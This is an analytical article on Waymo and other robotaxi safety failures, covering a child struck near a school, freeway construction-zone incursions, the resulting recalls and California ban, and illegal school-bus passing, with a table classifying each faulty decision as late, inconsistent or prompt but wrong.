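A slightly lower speed could have prevented the collision. At 15 mph, with the same response time and braking, the car would have needed 3.2 metres to stop, and it had more than 3.6 metres available. This calculation relies on Waymo's own figures and assumes that the child would have been in the same place. The speed limit at the collision site was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended only about 12 metres before it.

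A driver can brake very quickly and still have approached too fast. NHTSA is investigating whether a Waymo car that struck a child near a school showed appropriate caution. *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) describes children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby.

### Freeway closures and a police traffic break

Waymo's freeway failures in 2026 caused no reported injuries or collisions. The chronology up to June comes from Waymo's own account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

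| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 April | One car drives past ramp closure signs into roadworks in Phoenix |
| 19 April | Five more events of the same kind follow, and Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has made changes |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 17 June | Waymo files a recall covering 3,871 vehicles |
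| July | Freeway rides resume |
| 5 November | Three cars enter a construction closure on US Route 101 |
| 6 November | A car tries to pass highway patrol vehicles that are holding back traffic in San Francisco |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |

Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports the July return, and Kelety's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) gives the November dates. Waymo also paused its freeway rides in other states.

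The recall report gives two possible causes. The software may not have recognised the roadworks, or it may have given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The report doesn't mention late processing, and in either case a faster computer would have made the same choice sooner.

These events may even be a sign that the robotic drivers behave consistently. Seven cars with the same type of robotic driver made a similar mistake on one day, whereas seven human drivers would probably not all have misread the cones. Waymo hasn't said how many of its cars passed the same roadworks correctly, so this can't be confirmed.

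CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the May incidents, said his car sped up despite construction signs, lights and police in the distance. He thought he and his fiancée were going to die. Crash rates and measurements of computing delay would not include his experience.

Robotic drivers can also obstruct emergency services by stopping. Waymo's cars repeatedly blocked first responders' vehicles in San Francisco in earlier years, according to Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. At the traffic break in November, by contrast, the car tried to get past when it should have held back. A single instruction, whether to stop more readily or to keep moving, can't fix both problems.

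### School buses: a correct stop followed by a wrong start

US law generally requires drivers to stop, and stay stopped, while a school bus is stopped with its red lights flashing. Waymo's cars often stopped and then drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces one cause to a software release of 20 August 2025.

The software already had a feature to keep the car from obstructing priority vehicles, including buses. The new release changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After that change, the software could classify a car waiting correctly for a school bus as being in the bus's way and make the car move off. This led cars to pass school buses illegally.

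Waymo found the first known case of one of its cars improperly passing a school bus on 22 September and installed a correction on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 citations from police or other authorities and no collisions. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported at least two dozen violations in Austin by January 2026, including at least four after the correction.

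Remote workers can also influence a robotic driver's decisions, as one of the January cases shows. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus on 12 January. The car sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human-driven vehicles passed the same bus. Even if the software were repeatable, a different worker might have given a different answer.

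On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the correction was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes the agency's finding that "a majority" of the incidents it identified came after 17 November 2025. This shows that the problem continued, but not that the cars became worse, because the period after the correction was much longer than the period before it and the fleet's mileage may have changed. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

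The company's cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week, so they must usually behave correctly. The failures could come from small differences between encounters, variation in the software's timing, or remote workers' answers. Replaying the recorded inputs several times could separate these causes, and NHTSA's planned repeatable tests could at least measure how often a car fails under fixed conditions.

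### Late, inconsistent or promptly wrong

Sorting whole crashes into these groups doesn't work well, because one crash can include several bad decisions. The table therefore sorts the decisions.

| Decision | Classification | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe: predicting the woman's path | inconsistent | labels kept changing and erased her history |
| Tempe: emergency braking | late | deliberate one-second pause |
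| Cruise: braking for the pedestrian | late | poor anticipation and tracking |
| Cruise: pulling over | prompt but wrong | software mistook the type of collision |
| Santa Monica: braking for the child | prompt, by Waymo's account | regulators are still examining the car's caution |
| Freeway closures: driving in | wrong, with no published sign of delay | wrong priorities or unrecognised roadworks |
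| Traffic break: trying to pass | wrong, timing unknown | no published cause |
| School buses: moving off | wrong, and inconsistent between software versions | changed prediction of what others intended |

The inconsistent behaviour in these cases does not show that the software was nondeterministic. At Tempe, the labels changed as the sensor readings changed, so the software might have made exactly the same errors in a replay. The school bus release changed the car's behaviour between versions, but that does not show whether either version would repeat its own decisions. None of the published accounts includes the repeated runs needed to establish whether the software was deterministic.

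Investigators did not attribute either the Tempe or the Cruise crash to an overloaded computer missing a deadline, but these two cases are weak evidence that such overruns are rare in crashes. Even if 78% of crashes involved an overrun, a random sample of two would have a 5% chance of including none. These two cases also weren't chosen at random. Investigators chose them because people were badly hurt, and the two companies' software is now years old. A brief computing delay that slightly worsened a minor crash would be unlikely to prompt a detailed public investigation.

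A few selected cases can still disprove a general claim. The Cruise car's restart shows that a decision can be extremely fast and dangerous. The three cars on Route 101 show that the earlier changes had not eliminated construction-zone errors. Engineers can also look elsewhere for the faults found in these cases, such as losing an object's history when its label changes. To estimate how common those faults are, researchers would need to know how often cars met similar situations and handled them well. Federal rules require companies to report crashes, but not miles driven, near misses or missed computing deadlines.
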